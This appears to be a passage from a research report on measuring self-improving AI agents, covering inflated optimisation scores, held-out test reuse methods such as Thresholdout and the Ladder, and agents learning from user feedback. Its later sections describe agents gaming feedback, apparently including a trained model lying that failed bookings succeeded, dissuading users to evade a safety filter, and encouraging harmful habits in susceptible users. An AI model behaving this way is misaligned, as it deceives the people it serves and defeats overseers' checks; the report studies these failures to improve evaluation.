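| GEPA, Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

Agrawal and colleagues measured GEPA's published gains on separate test tasks, so these figures don't cast doubt on those gains. The figures are less well established than the preregistered results because Hu and Tang changed the budget and added a measure after the first runs had finished.

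GEPA's instructions for TREC were about equally good with a selection set of 16 items or 256. Each run in the table had a budget of 1,000 scored attempts, and a small set leaves more of that budget for trying new versions. With 256 items, GEPA had found only three versions when the budget ran out. When Hu and Tang extended the budget to 2,250, the overstatement on TREC with 16 items rose to 26.5 points, but the held-out gain was still about the same as with 256 items. A developer can therefore have good reasons to search with a small selection set, but should not report its score as the result.

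The overstatement also persists when there is little left to improve. When GEPA started from a good set of instructions and used 16 items, its own score rose by 25 points on both TREC and Banking77, while the real gains were 1.6 points on TREC and 4.1 on Banking77.

### A correction with 64 unused tasks

The simplest correction is to score the first and latest versions on tasks the loop has never used. Hu and Tang tried this on 151 completed runs with 16 selection items. Scoring both versions on 64 unused items takes 128 scored attempts, a tenth of the number the loop uses on its candidates.

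The loops' own scores overstated their gains by 10.8 points on average. A held-out check of 64 items removed this bias, but a single check still had a root-mean-square error of 5.7 points, compared with 15.5 for the loop's own score. The average real gain in these runs was 6.2 points, so one check of this size can't reliably tell a good run from a useless one. Doubling the check to 128 items reduced the error only to 4.4 points, and measuring a gain of a few points takes several hundred items.

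A loop can also estimate h² from its own records and shrink each winner's lead accordingly, which needs no new data. This removed most of the average bias too, but the typical error was 10.7 points. It shrank the gains too much on TREC and too little on the other two tasks, because the loop's own records can't show luck that all the candidates share.

### When the score is a user's rating

All these loops learned from tasks with known answers, without live users or agents working through several steps. The argument about luck doesn't depend on where the score comes from, so it also applies to a loop that keeps the version with the best ratings, although the amount of noise will differ. An agent's results vary from run to run even on the same task, and Hu and Tang expect this variation to make the winner's curse larger.

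Ratings add noise because different customers usually rate each version. Suppose 60% of the travel agent's customers give a thumbs-up. The noise per rating is then 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, almost five times the 0.05 in the example, where every candidate attempted the same tasks. With four candidates, a true spread of 3 points and 256 ratings per candidate, the overstatement would be about 2.3 points instead of 0.6. Reducing it to 0.6 would take about 1,230 ratings per candidate.

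Ratings from new customers would correct for luck, just as unused tasks do. They would measure how much customers actually prefer the new version, but that preference may not reflect how often it books the right trip.

### When a loop fits its tasks

A larger selection set reduces the effect of luck, but a loop can also fit the peculiarities of its tasks. The instructions, tools and code around a model are often called its "harness", and the risk is greater when the loop can rewrite the code as well as the instructions. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) tested such a loop on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. The loop revised the code using 45 tasks, and scores on another 10 decided which version to keep. On the remaining 34, the success rate changed by +1.2, 0.0 and −1.4 points for three models. With so few test tasks, a modest real gain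 could have gone unnoticed, but a large one would probably have shown.

Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, worked out where such gains come from. They gave the old code as much computing time as the new code used, for example by running it several times and combining the answers. They also made a copy of the new code with its detected shortcuts removed. This splits the gain on the practice tasks into three parts:

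- extra computation = score of the old code with more computing time − score of the old code
- overfitting = score of the new code − its score without the shortcuts
- remainder = score of the new code without the shortcuts − score of the old code with more computing time

Across 21 combinations of model, task and method with significant gains, overfitting accounted for an average of 54% of the gain and extra computation for 14%. An AI agent searched for the shortcuts and a person checked its proposals, but they probably missed some, so the rest of the gain is an upper limit on general improvement.

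One of the benchmarks, LiveMath, consists of multiple-choice questions about research mathematics. In 21 of its 35 practice questions, one option was a statement that another option was correct but a stronger result could be proven, and this statement was always the right answer. All three methods that Ding and colleagues tested found the pattern. The held-out questions contained it too, so using it also raised scores on an ordinary held-out test. One small model with the new code correctly answered all 53 held-out questions that included such an option, but only 22 of the other 71.

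Choosing the version on a separate validation set helped in 10 of 16 cases and hurt in 6. It can't remove a shortcut that also works on the validation questions. The developer needs tasks from another source to find out whether the improvement depends on such a shortcut.

### Restraining the edits

Xia, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RRSI*, ran that kind of test. They let a loop improve an agent's code on one suite of tasks, then ran the final code unchanged on others. Claude Opus 4.8 served as the agent's model throughout. Gains are in points, with 95% intervals for the new tasks:

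| Tuned on | Gain there | Tested on | Gain there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 6.0 | SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 1.8 (1.1 to 4.0) |
| Harvey LAB, 120 legal tasks | 1.1 | Harvey LAB, 40 other tasks | 2.3 (0.9 to 3.8) |
| | | JobBench (professional work) | 4.7 (2.9 to 7.4) |
| | | GDPval (professional work) | 3.5 (1.8 to 6.9) |
| | | APEX-Agents (professional work) | 3.7 (1.4 to 7.5) |
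| EngDesign (engineering) | 4.9 | Frontier-Eng (engineering) | 4.3 (1.1 to 12.1) |

The intervals account for the choice of test tasks but not for chance variation in tuning. To check that variation, the team repeated each tuning run once, and no gain on the new tasks changed by more than 0.6 points. AI judges graded the legal and professional work, so some of the gains there might reflect code tuned to the judges' preferences. But gains also appeared on the engineering tasks, which were graded by simulation.

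RRSI's remedy is to restrain which changes the loop may propose and keep:

1. Early candidates may combine three or four edits. The limit falls to one by the end, so that the developer can tell which edit caused a change in score.
2. The proposing model sees a record of every earlier edit and its result, so it need not test failed ideas again.
3. Before scoring, another model reads the changed code and rejects anything that contains task names, answers or other details of the practice suite.
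4. The team runs the unchanged agent several times to measure how much its score varies by chance. A candidate may not fall below the best score so far by more than this margin.
5. A gain larger than the margin has to justify its cost. In the coding runs, a candidate could use 10% more tokens, plus 25% for each additional success. A candidate with a smaller gain needs something else in its favour, such as lower cost.
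6. The loop marks parts of the code that have brought no recent gain for removal.

Xia, Han and colleagues compared this approach with other methods, all tuned on the same legal tasks:

| Version | Legal practice tasks | Held-out legal tasks | Average of the three professional suites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 |
| Meta-Harness | 93.0 | 89.2 | 40.6 |
| TTHE | 91.1 | 88.5 | 38.0 |
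| RRSI without its restraints | 92.8 | 88.9 | 40.3 |
| RRSI | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 |

These methods' scores barely differed on the held-out legal tasks but differed more on the other suites. TTHE had built up about 8,500 words of instructions, some of which applied only to marked-up versions of legal documents. RRSI accepted four of 32 candidate edits, mostly general checks on the file the agent had just written. Part of RRSI's gain may still come from extra computation, since its final code used 55% more tokens than the original.

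*TransHarness* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a rival team, reports less success with RRSI. The team tuned a different agent on 100 software tasks and tested it on 113 tasks from another benchmark, DeepSWE. None of RRSI's candidates passed the method's own acceptance rule, so a developer following it would have kept the original code. The team tested the candidate with the best practice score anyway. It fixed 11.5% of attempts and broke 11.2%, a net gain of 0.3 points. Meta-Harness improved by 2.0 points on the practice tasks and lost 4.1 on the new ones. The team's own method gained 3.2 points, with an interval from −2.4 to 8.8, so even this gain could be due to chance.

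## Keeping a held-out set valid when it is used repeatedly

A held-out set can correct a loop's inflated score only as long as the set's scores don't guide the next change. Suppose the travel agent's developer runs the same 100 held-out tasks every Friday. One week the score falls from 58% to 55%, so the developer undoes the update. The next week it rises to 60%, so the developer keeps the new version. The developer is now using the held-out tasks as a selection set, which will probably lead to *adaptive overfitting*, where the agent comes to fit a test set because that set's scores have guided earlier choices.

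Scores alone are enough to cause overfitting to a held-out set, as Blum and Hardt showed in *The Ladder* (2015) with an attack on machine-learning competitions. Entrants submit answers to a hidden test, and a public leaderboard shows their scores. The attacker submits many random lists of yes/no answers, keeps the lists that score at least 50%, and then submits their majority answer to each question. With 100 questions and 100 random lists, the final entry would get about 70% right, but it would do no better than a coin toss on other questions.

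Checking results against a held-out set as a precaution can also make it unreliable. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label set by coin toss. The analyst kept only attributes whose correlation with the label held in both sets, and combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. It scored above 63% on the held-out set, although no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. The score was inflated because the analyst had already used the held-out examples to choose the attributes.

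### How exam tasks reach a learning agent

An agent that learns from users can also take in the exam tasks themselves:

| Route | Example for the travel agent | Prevention |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | The agent saves a note about a trip it booked during the exam | Examine a snapshot that can't write to its permanent memory |
| User logs | The exam runs through the live service, and a nightly job collects its conversations as user feedback | Label exam conversations and keep them out of all learning data |
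| Graders' comments | A judge model explains that the agent missed a baggage rule, and an optimiser adds the rule to the instructions | Release scores without explanations |
| Failures | The developer turns failed exam tasks into practice tasks | Remove those tasks from the exam |
| Later practice | A real customer asks for a trip that is in the exam, and corrects the agent | Compare every new batch of practice requests with the exam |

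Splitting the tasks carefully at the start doesn't close the last route, because the agent never stops practicing. The developer can easily check the other routes by giving passengers in the held-out tasks invented names that occur nowhere else, then searching the agent's memory, instructions and training data for those names.

Some recommended workflows deliberately turn an agent's failures into practice tasks. In *Driving the Agent Quality Flywheel from Your Coding Agent*, Melnyk and Dai (2026) describe a Google tool that builds test cases from simulated users or records of real use, grades the agent, explains its failures, proposes a fix and runs the cases again. Their example is a trip planner that sometimes ignored changes a user made mid-conversation. On 25 simulated conversations, the share of ignored changes fell from 21% to 5%. The tool sensibly keeps the grader separate from whatever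 proposes the fix, but the failures in these conversations had already shaped the fix, so the drop is a gain on practice tasks.

The system in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) follows stricter rules. It splits the test cases once and freezes the split. The models that write changes never see a held-out case, its expected result or a transcript of the agent's attempt, and the system extracts only the overall pass rate from the held-out set. In the largest test, the score rose by 11.1 points on 81 practice cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out ones. The paper presents this as its only defensible claim of generalisation, but 10.5 points on 19 cases is a net change of two cases, which could easily be luck. The other held-out sets had four to eight cases, and the system doesn't hold any out when there are fewer than 20 cases in total.

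### Thresholdout

Even a pass rate reveals something each time the developer sees it. Dwork and colleagues' method, Thresholdout, limits how much. The developer sends each new version to a program that alone has access to the held-out set:

1. The program computes the version's average score on the practice tasks and on the held-out set.
2. It adds random noise to a threshold, such as 4 points.
3. If the two averages differ by no more than the noisy threshold, it returns the practice score, so the developer learns only that the two are close.
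4. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out score with a little noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

A version of the travel agent that scores 61% on practice tasks and 59% on held-out tasks would normally get the answer 61%. A version that scores 81% on practice tasks and 58% on held-out tasks would get the held-out score with noise added, such as 57.6%. The noise hides the influence of any single held-out task, which makes it hard to fit later versions to individual tasks.

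Thresholdout guarantees that, with high probability, every answer is within a chosen error of the true score until the budget runs out. This assumes the held-out tasks are independent draws from the requests the developer cares about, and that nobody sees them except through the program. Developers can ask a very large number of questions, because only those that reveal a gap between the training and held-out scores use up the budget. In the coin-toss simulation, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting, and its reported accuracy was off by at most about 4 points, the size of the threshold.

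Agent developers rarely have enough tasks for this guarantee. To keep errors below 10 points with 95% probability for 100 versions and a budget of 10, the formula in the proof requires about 14 million held-out tasks. Dwork and colleagues say that the proof's settings are not meant for direct use, and they used looser ones in their simulation. An agent that memorises its practice tasks would use up the budget quickly, since nearly every version would show a large gap between its practice and held-out scores. The proof holds for any first estimate, so the developer could replace the practice score with the score on a selection set, which is usually closer to the held-out score.

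### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's own remedy, the Ladder, reports only the best score so far. The developer chooses a margin, and the program handles each new version as follows:

1. It scores the version on the held-out set without showing the result.
2. If the score beats the reported best by more than the margin, it rounds the score to the nearest multiple of the margin and reports that as the new best.
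3. Otherwise it repeats the old best.

With a margin of 5 points, six versions of the travel agent might produce these reports:

| Version (invented numbers) | Hidden score | Needed for a new report | Reported best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | | 50% |
| A | 53% | above 55% | 50% |
| B | 57% | above 55% | 55% |
| C | 59% | above 60% | 55% |
| D | 52% | above 60% | 55% |
| E | 63% | above 60% | 65% |

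The developer learns that B and E were clear improvements, but can't tell C, which was slightly better than B, from D, which was worse. The reported best starts at 50% and can rise at most ten times, however many versions the developer submits, so the developer gets little information that later versions could exploit.

For n held-out tasks, t versions, a margin η and an additional error ε, Blum and Hardt proved that

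chance that the reported best is off by more than ε + η ≤ exp(−2ε²n + (1/η + 2) · ln(4t/η) + 1)

"Off" here means the distance from the best true score among all versions so far. The Ladder needs less data than Thresholdout because it doesn't guarantee an estimate for every version. Like Thresholdout, it assumes that the tasks are independent and that nobody sees them. With 100 versions and both η and ε at 5 points, the bound still requires about 40,000 tasks for 95% certainty, and it guarantees nothing with 100 tasks.

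The practical version requires an improvement of one standard error instead of a preset margin, calculated from the two agent versions' results on the same tasks. If 10 of 100 tasks improved and 4 got worse, the standard error would be nearly 4 points. Blum and Hardt ran the random-answer attack against this method with 4,000 hidden labels. Its scores showed only a small bias, while an ordinary leaderboard's scores became badly wrong.

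They also replayed 1,785 real submissions from a photo-rating competition on Kaggle. The Ladder produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle's leaderboard, and the differences weren't statistically significant. Little overfitting had occurred in that competition, so the replay shows that the Ladder does no harm to an honest contest, but it doesn't show that the Ladder was needed.

A leaderboard entrant with several accounts gets a separate set of reports for each. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) gives a bound in which the data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A company that runs ten improvement loops, each with its own Ladder on the same tasks, has a similar problem and should put all ten through a single Ladder.

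### What happened to image classifiers

The most popular test sets in machine learning have stayed useful despite years of reuse, which suggests that reuse does less damage than the worst case implies. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues built new test sets for two photograph collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, closely following the original procedures, and re-tested existing classifiers on them. Accuracy fell by 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10 and by 11% to 14% on ImageNet, but the ranking of the classifiers stayed almost exactly the same.

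Each point gained on the old test set also corresponded to a gain of more than one point on the new one. Adaptive overfitting should have made the gains on the new set smaller, because part of each gain on the old set would have been false. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) cites further studies in which reuse did less damage than theory allows. Blum and Hardt suggest this is because a researcher who only checks whether a new model clearly beats the previous best is in effect following the Ladder.

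This is good evidence that reusing a test set need not ruin it, but reuse is riskier for agents. ImageNet's usual test set has 50,000 images, so the standard error of a score near 50% is about 0.2 percentage points. With 100 agent tasks it is 5 points, so a search can gain much more by selecting versions that scored well by chance. Automatic search also checks the score after every edit, and often reads the failed attempts too.

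*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) tested such a search. In each round, a program proposed one change to a question-answering system's memory or its method of choosing evidence, and kept the change if the score rose on 20 fixed questions. The average gain on those questions reached 24.4 points, increasingly exceeding the gain on 100 test questions. The program used the same 20 questions to propose and judge changes, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of seeing scores from that of learning from the questions.

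### PACE: a test for each edit

A loop can make its decisions less dependent on luck by demanding stronger evidence for each edit. Shawn (2026), in *PACE*, treats the decision as a betting game. As in McNemar's test, only tasks on which the current version and the candidate get different results count. The loop starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets half of it on the candidate at every such task:

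- If only the candidate succeeds, the stake grows by half.
- If only the current version succeeds, the stake halves.
- If the stake reaches 20, the loop accepts the candidate and stops testing.
- If the tasks run out first, the loop rejects it.

Eight wins in a row are enough to bring the stake to 20 (1.5⁸ is about 25.6). With one loss, it takes ten wins. If the candidate is no better, the bets are at best fair, so the stake doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. This holds even though the loop checks the stake after every task, whereas an ordinary test allows only one check, at a sample size fixed in advance.

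Shawn tested PACE on three small Qwen2.5 models that solved school maths problems while another model edited their instructions. Each loop reused the same 40 tasks to decide which edits to keep, and Shawn measured the true effect on 120 separate tasks. In one experiment, the starting instructions contained a harmful sentence, so removing it was a large, known improvement. With the 3-billion-parameter model, a simple rule of keeping any edit that raised the score gained 54 points on average, with a standard deviation of 30 across five runs. PACE gained 74, with a standard deviation of 4. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, both methods gained 57 points, but 42% of the edits the simple rule accepted brought no measured benefit.

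In a second experiment, no large improvement was available and the models' answers varied at random. The simple rule accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and the smallest model lost 4.9 points. PACE accepted fewer than one change per run. An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of tasks did about as well in both experiments, so PACE's main advantages over it are that it can stop early and works better with small sets or strict error limits. PACE used about 18% fewer evaluations than the simple rule.

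PACE can miss small improvements. When the available gain was only about 18 points, it captured 14 and the simple rule captured all 18. Because PACE bets half its stake each time, the stake tends to shrink unless the candidate wins at least 63% of the tasks where its result differs from the current agent's. A candidate that fixes 12% of all tasks and breaks 8% wins only 60% of those, so PACE would usually reject this real 4-point gain even with thousands of tasks. A smaller bet would lower the 63% threshold.

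The 5% limit applies to each candidate separately, so it would allow up to ten false acceptances on average among 200 useless candidates. It also depends on the candidate being fixed before the test and the tasks being fresh. Hu and Tang point out that a loop breaks these conditions if it tests the best of several candidates or reuses its tasks in later generations. Their preregistered runs did not reproduce the harm that Shawn found when no real improvement was available.

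*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* proposes a method called REUSE that aims to control errors over a whole run. The loop receives only the decision to accept or reject each change, not the score. REUSE divides the permitted error among all possible sequences of these decisions. Twenty decisions with at most two acceptances have only 211 possible sequences, few enough to allow for all of them.

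### SIREN: an honest report after the search

PACE decides what to keep, while SIREN estimates how well the outcome of a finished search will perform. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, describe the procedure:

1. End the search and freeze a shortlist of candidate versions.
2. Take a pool of tasks that the search never used and split it at random into two halves.
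3. Score every candidate on the first half, and give higher-scoring candidates more weight.
4. Score them all on the second half, and average those scores with the weights from step 3.
5. Repeat with new splits, ten in the main experiments, and average the results.
6. Calculate the uncertainty by giving the tasks random weights many times. This captures both the noise in the scores and the effect of each task on the choice of candidates.

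A candidate with score s gets a weight proportional to exp(s/τ), where τ sets how strongly the weights favour high scores. The experiments used τ = 1 with scores between 0 and 1, so if two candidates scored 80% and 70%, their weights would be 52% and 48%. With weights this even, SIREN's estimate is close to the shortlist's average score. That suits a developer who would deploy a candidate at random with those probabilities, but it will usually be too low for one who deploys the top scorer. A smaller τ moves the estimate towards the top scorer, but the statistical theory requires the weights to change smoothly, so it doesn't directly cover always picking the candidate with the highest score.

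The experiments used eleven open models on multiple-choice questions in maths and law, with two search methods and four search budgets. The winning candidate's score on the pool used to select it was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference value, while SIREN's average error was at most 0.2 points. On law questions after a random search, SIREN correctly showed whether tuning had beaten the default instructions in 42 of 44 cases, compared with 15 for the winner's score. After a more sophisticated search, both were right in 40 of 44. The comparison favours SIREN because the reference value follows SIREN's own weighting rule, and part of the winner's apparent error is the difference between the best candidate and a weighted average.

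The confidence intervals are also conditional on the search the developer ran, so they don't measure how much the result would vary if the developer repeated it. They also rely on large-sample approximations that may be poor with a few dozen agent tasks.

### What the practical measures cost

Most developers will rely on simpler precautions, which they can combine:

| Measure | Protects against | Cost |
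|---|---|---|
| Private set, run by people outside the development team | Tasks that leak into memory, logs or instructions | The developer can't study the failures, and outsiders can't check the tasks for mistakes |
| Few or coarse reports, as with the Ladder | Steering by small changes in the score | Small real improvements go unnoticed |
| Newly written tasks in each round | Everything that earlier rounds revealed | Someone has to write and check them, and their difficulty will vary |
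| A final set opened once | All steering by its scores | Its tasks can't help to improve the agent, and it gives only one measurement |

Even a private held-out set loses validity if the developer sees a precise score after every update, so privacy works best when the developer also gets limited results. A company can have a separate team hold the set, run the evaluation once a month, and report only whether the new version passed.

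Replacing held-out tasks with new ones fixes the loss of validity from repeated use, but it makes scores hard to compare over time. Recht and colleagues closely followed the original procedures when they built new image test sets, and the new images were still harder. The agent's previous version therefore has to attempt the new tasks too, as with tasks from a later month, which doubles the number of runs. The agent can now practise on the retired tasks.

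A final set must be large enough to answer the question the first time it is used. In the earlier paired comparison, 400 tasks were enough to confirm a 6-point gain, but 100 would not have been. Competition organisers accept the need for a large final set. In the photo-rating contest, Kaggle used 3,600 test photographs for the public leaderboard and reserved 8,400 for the final ranking.

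## When users reward failure

Fresh tasks and guarded scores protect a held-out test from luck and leaks, but they don't help if the test measures the wrong thing. The travel agent that learned to reassure its customers earned 26 more thanks on 100 held-out requests, but made only 8 more correct bookings. Recording both results for every request shows where the extra thanks came from:

| 100 held-out requests (invented numbers) | Before learning | After learning |
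|---|---|---|
| Correct, customer gave thanks | 45 | 55 |
| Correct, no thanks | 5 | 3 |
| Failed, customer gave thanks | 17 | 33 |
| Failed, no thanks | 33 | 9 |

Of the 26 additional thanked requests, 10 were correct bookings and 16 were failures. In general,

thanks rate = success rate × share of successes thanked + failure rate × share of failures thanked

The share of failures that customers thanked the agent for rose from 34% to 79% as it learned. If customers were merely unreliable, this share and the share of successes they thanked it for would have stayed the same. The real gain of 8 points would then have raised the thanks rate by only about 4.5 points (8 × (0.90 − 0.34)), and a test scored by thanks would have understated the improvement. A rise in thanked failures is the most direct sign of *feedback gaming*, which is behaviour that wins good feedback without serving the user.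 It isn't proof, because the failures that remain after learning may be harder to notice. The developer can reduce this doubt by comparing only the requests that the agent failed both before and after learning.

Evaluators can detect when users reward failure only if they check the outcome of each request independently, such as by examining the state of the database, running a software test or having an expert inspect the booking. The agent's own assessment of its work is not independent. A judge model that reads only the conversation is also a poor substitute, because it has no more information than the customer had.

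### Nightly lessons in a simulated shop

Kongsilp studied agents that keep learning from unreliable judgments, and tested them with exams scored on the true outcome. The agents were Qwen3 models with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters, small enough to run on a phone. Each day an agent attempted 30 new tasks, a simulated user reacted to each attempt, and a judge decided which attempts were good enough to learn from. Each night a program trained a small set of added weights on those attempts and others selected recently, leaving the base model unchanged. There were 127 runs, the longest lasting a year.

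Most of them took place in WebShop, the simulated shopping site. The exam used the same 50 held-out requests each time, usually every morning, and scored each purchase from 0 to 100 by how well it matched the request. In the first experiment the users reacted plainly to what the agent had bought, and only the judge differed:

| What decided which attempts became lessons | Average exam score on day 14 |
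|---|---|
| The true outcome | 63 |
| The user's verdict, read without error | 42 |
| The agent's own judgment | 27 |
| The agent's own judgment, with the user's words | 23 |
| No learning | 14 |

Agents that judged themselves learned quickly at first. By day 7 they averaged 55 without the user's words and 45 with them, compared with 62 for agents that learned from true outcomes. By day 14 every self-judging agent had fallen below its day 7 score. Kongsilp then ran a year-long test of five self-judging agents that also received the user's words. Their average peaked at 52 around day 6, was back at its starting level by day 14 and ended the year at 5. A single agent that learned from true outcomes ended the year at 61.

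Part of the gap may instead come from differences in training. When any judge other than the true outcome rejected an attempt, the agent got a second try, and the program also trained it to prefer a successful retry over the failed attempt. Agents that learned from true outcomes got neither the retries nor the extra training. Changing the design of the added weights might have protected earlier learning, but it did not prevent the decline.

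### Polite customers who give up

As an alternative to self-judgment, Kongsilp built three versions of a separate small model that read the user's reaction and stayed fixed during the run. The first was trained on labelled reactions from real chats and worked fairly well with the plain users. Agents using it averaged 40 on day 14, after at most seven lessons each.

The second version had learned from a larger model's labels, and its users were more lifelike. If the agent bought nothing, the user gave up politely half of the time, repeated the request 30% of the time and otherwise stayed silent. After one such failure, the user wrote, "That's perfectly fine, thank you so much for trying to help me!" The reader gave this message the top score with 92% confidence, so the agent learned from the failed attempt as if it had succeeded. Three of the five agents learned from such messages on the first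 night, dropped to scores between 0 and 3 the next day, and never recovered. The other two reached 55 and 57.

A few bad lessons could do so much damage because the agents had learned a simple skill, completing a purchase. Before learning, they bought something on 19% of exam tasks and usually ran out of steps. After two weeks of learning from true outcomes, they bought something on 99%, but their purchases matched the requests no better than before (an average of 63 points, compared with 67). Nearly all of the rise in average score from 13 to about 62 therefore came from completing more purchases, and the agents whose scores collapsed had stopped buying. Agents might learn and lose a subtler skill more slowly.

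The third reader first decided whether a reaction was a clear verdict on the result, and scored it only if it was. Kongsilp tested this reader on recorded reactions from the previous experiment, where it misread 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints as success, compared with 15.8% for the second version. It also recognised fewer plain acceptances (59%, down from 70%). This comparison makes the new reader look better than it is, because its labelling guide included an example almost identical to the message above.

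With the third reader, four of five agents scored between 53 and 60 on day 14. The fifth had fallen to 0 after learning from a single give-up on the first night. The method would have looked mostly successful if the evaluation had ended on day 14, but by day 60 the other four had dropped to between 9 and 22. Only 2% to 10% of their lessons were failures, but they had only about two lessons a day, while the agents that learned from true outcomes had at least 20. Having so few lessons may have caused the decline. Kongsilp suggests testing this by limiting an agent that learns from true outcomes to two lessons a day, but did not run the test.

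Across 97 of the two-week runs, final scores tended to be lower when a larger share of the lessons came from failures (a rank correlation of −0.81, or −0.61 without the agents that learned from true outcomes). This correlation is partly circular, since a collapsed agent produces only failures to learn from. The first night gives better evidence because all the agents started at about the same level. Seven of the 20 agents with a reader learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of those seven ended at 3 or below. Of the other 13, one never learned anything and ended at 6, and the rest ended at 28 or above.

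### Customers who cannot check the result

In the shop, the simulated user always knew what the agent had bought. Kongsilp's last experiment used τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark, where the customer can't see the database. Gemini 3 Flash played the customer, and the agent had to change bookings or orders while following a written policy. Agents practised on airline and retail tasks for 30 days, and their exams also included telecom tasks, which they never practised.

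Before any learning, the third reader judged 292 conversations and accepted 34 as successes, but 20 of those 34 had failed. The customers were sincerely grateful for work the agent had not done, or had done with the wrong payment method or against the rules. On retail tasks, the reader accepted 50% of the successes and 6% of the failures. On airline tasks, it accepted 6% of the successes and 30% of the failures, so acceptance there was evidence of failure. One likely reason is that some airline tasks require the agent to refuse what the customer wants, and refused customers have little reason to say thank you.

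These rates determine how many bad lessons an agent will learn:

failed share of lessons = (1 − p) · f / (p · t + (1 − p) · f)

Here p is the agent's success rate, t is the share of successes that the judge accepts and f is the share of failures that it accepts. An agent that starts out solving 11% of retail tasks, as the larger model did, would draw 49% of its lessons from failures. With the same customers, an agent that solved 60% of them would draw 7% of its lessons from failures. In the airline domain, the share would be 94% at a success rate of 25%. These figures are rough because the rates come from few conversations, but they show how a decline can sustain itself. When an agent gets worse, a larger share of its lessons comes from failures, which can make it worse still. The figures also suggest that this problem would affect stronger agents less in domains like retail.

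The actual runs produced the 80% share of failed lessons mentioned earlier. The table shows the share of exam tasks solved on day 0 and day 30, averaged over three runs:

| Model and judge | Airline | Retail | Telecom (never practised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, true outcome | 28% → 35% | 11% → 6% | 32% → 10% |
| 1.7B, reader | 25% → 2% | 11% → 3% | 33% → 8% |
| 0.6B, true outcome | 32% → 32% | 5% → 5% | 32% → 12% |
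| 0.6B, reader | 35% → 35% | 5% → 5% | 31% → 17% |

The larger agents that learned from customers' reactions almost stopped solving airline tasks. If the same reader that interpreted those reactions had also scored the test, it would have counted many failures as successes because customers had thanked the agent.

Learning from true outcomes did not prevent all the damage, as agents trained this way still lost about 20 points in telecom. About three quarters of their lessons came from the airline domain, where small models succeed most often, so training may have narrowed their skills. A developer who tested only the practised domains would have missed this loss, even if they could check outcomes perfectly.

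The evidence is weak in places. One airline task is worth 5 points, and Kongsilp treats changes under about 10 points as noise. Over all exam tasks, the larger agents ended at 4% with the reader and 13% with true outcomes, but three runs of each are too few to establish a difference. No agent went through the 30 days without learning, so there is no control for other causes of the falling scores. All the users were simulated, and models this small may be unusually easy to damage.

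### The agent that lied about bookings

Kongsilp's agents learned to fail because they imitated failures that customers had mistaken for successes. An agent can also learn to cause the mistake. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. Each round of their training went as follows:

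1. The agent talks with many simulated users, and no opening situation occurs twice.
2. Another language model plays the users and rates the agent's replies from 1 to 10.
3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations count as thumbs-up, and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. Training makes the agent's replies in the first group more likely and those in the second group less likely.
5. The new version talks with users in the next round, until the ratings stop rising.

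In one setting, users asked the agent to book flights, hotels, restaurants or event tickets. The booking tool always returned an error, which the users could not see. When the agent admitted the error, users tended to rate it badly. After training, the agent claimed that the booking had succeeded, or carried on as if it had never tried to book. Sometimes it questioned the plan instead, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

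To catch the lie, the evaluation has to compare what the agent told the customer with what the booking database contains. Checking the database alone would give an honest agent and a lying one the same score, because no booking exists whether the agent admits the error or hides it.

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the behaviour by having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. They showed this judge the tool's errors and told it that users could not see them. The agent stopped lying about successful bookings but learned to talk customers out of booking, which was harder for the judge to recognise. If the developer had counted only false claims of success, the filter would have appeared to solve the problem.

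The gaming also carried over to kinds of situations that the agent had not trained on, and sometimes to entirely different settings. A model trained to advise users on risky decisions, such as whether to try gambling, consistently lied about bookings, although it had never been trained on booking tasks. A held-out test scored by user ratings would therefore have shown excellent transfer.

### Harm to a few users

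Most people would not reward a chatbot for encouraging harmful habits such as addiction, so Williams and colleagues also tested a population in which only some users did. The conversations resembled therapy, and the agent saw notes on each user's background and character. Even when just 2% of users rewarded this encouragement, the agent learned to give it to them and gave appropriate advice to the rest.

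The notes described susceptible users as gullible or dependent, which made them easy to recognise. But when half the users were susceptible and only a favourite colour distinguished them, the agent learned that sign too, and faster. When the users' opening messages were identical, it relied on how the conversation developed, and gave harmful replies in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with other users.

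Standard safety tests often missed the change. Two tests measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and one measured toxic language. Many of the trained models scored about the same as before training, and those that had learned to target 2% of users showed no difference. Mixing general safety examples into the training improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. The tests used ordinary prompts, which did not contain the signs that triggered that behaviour.

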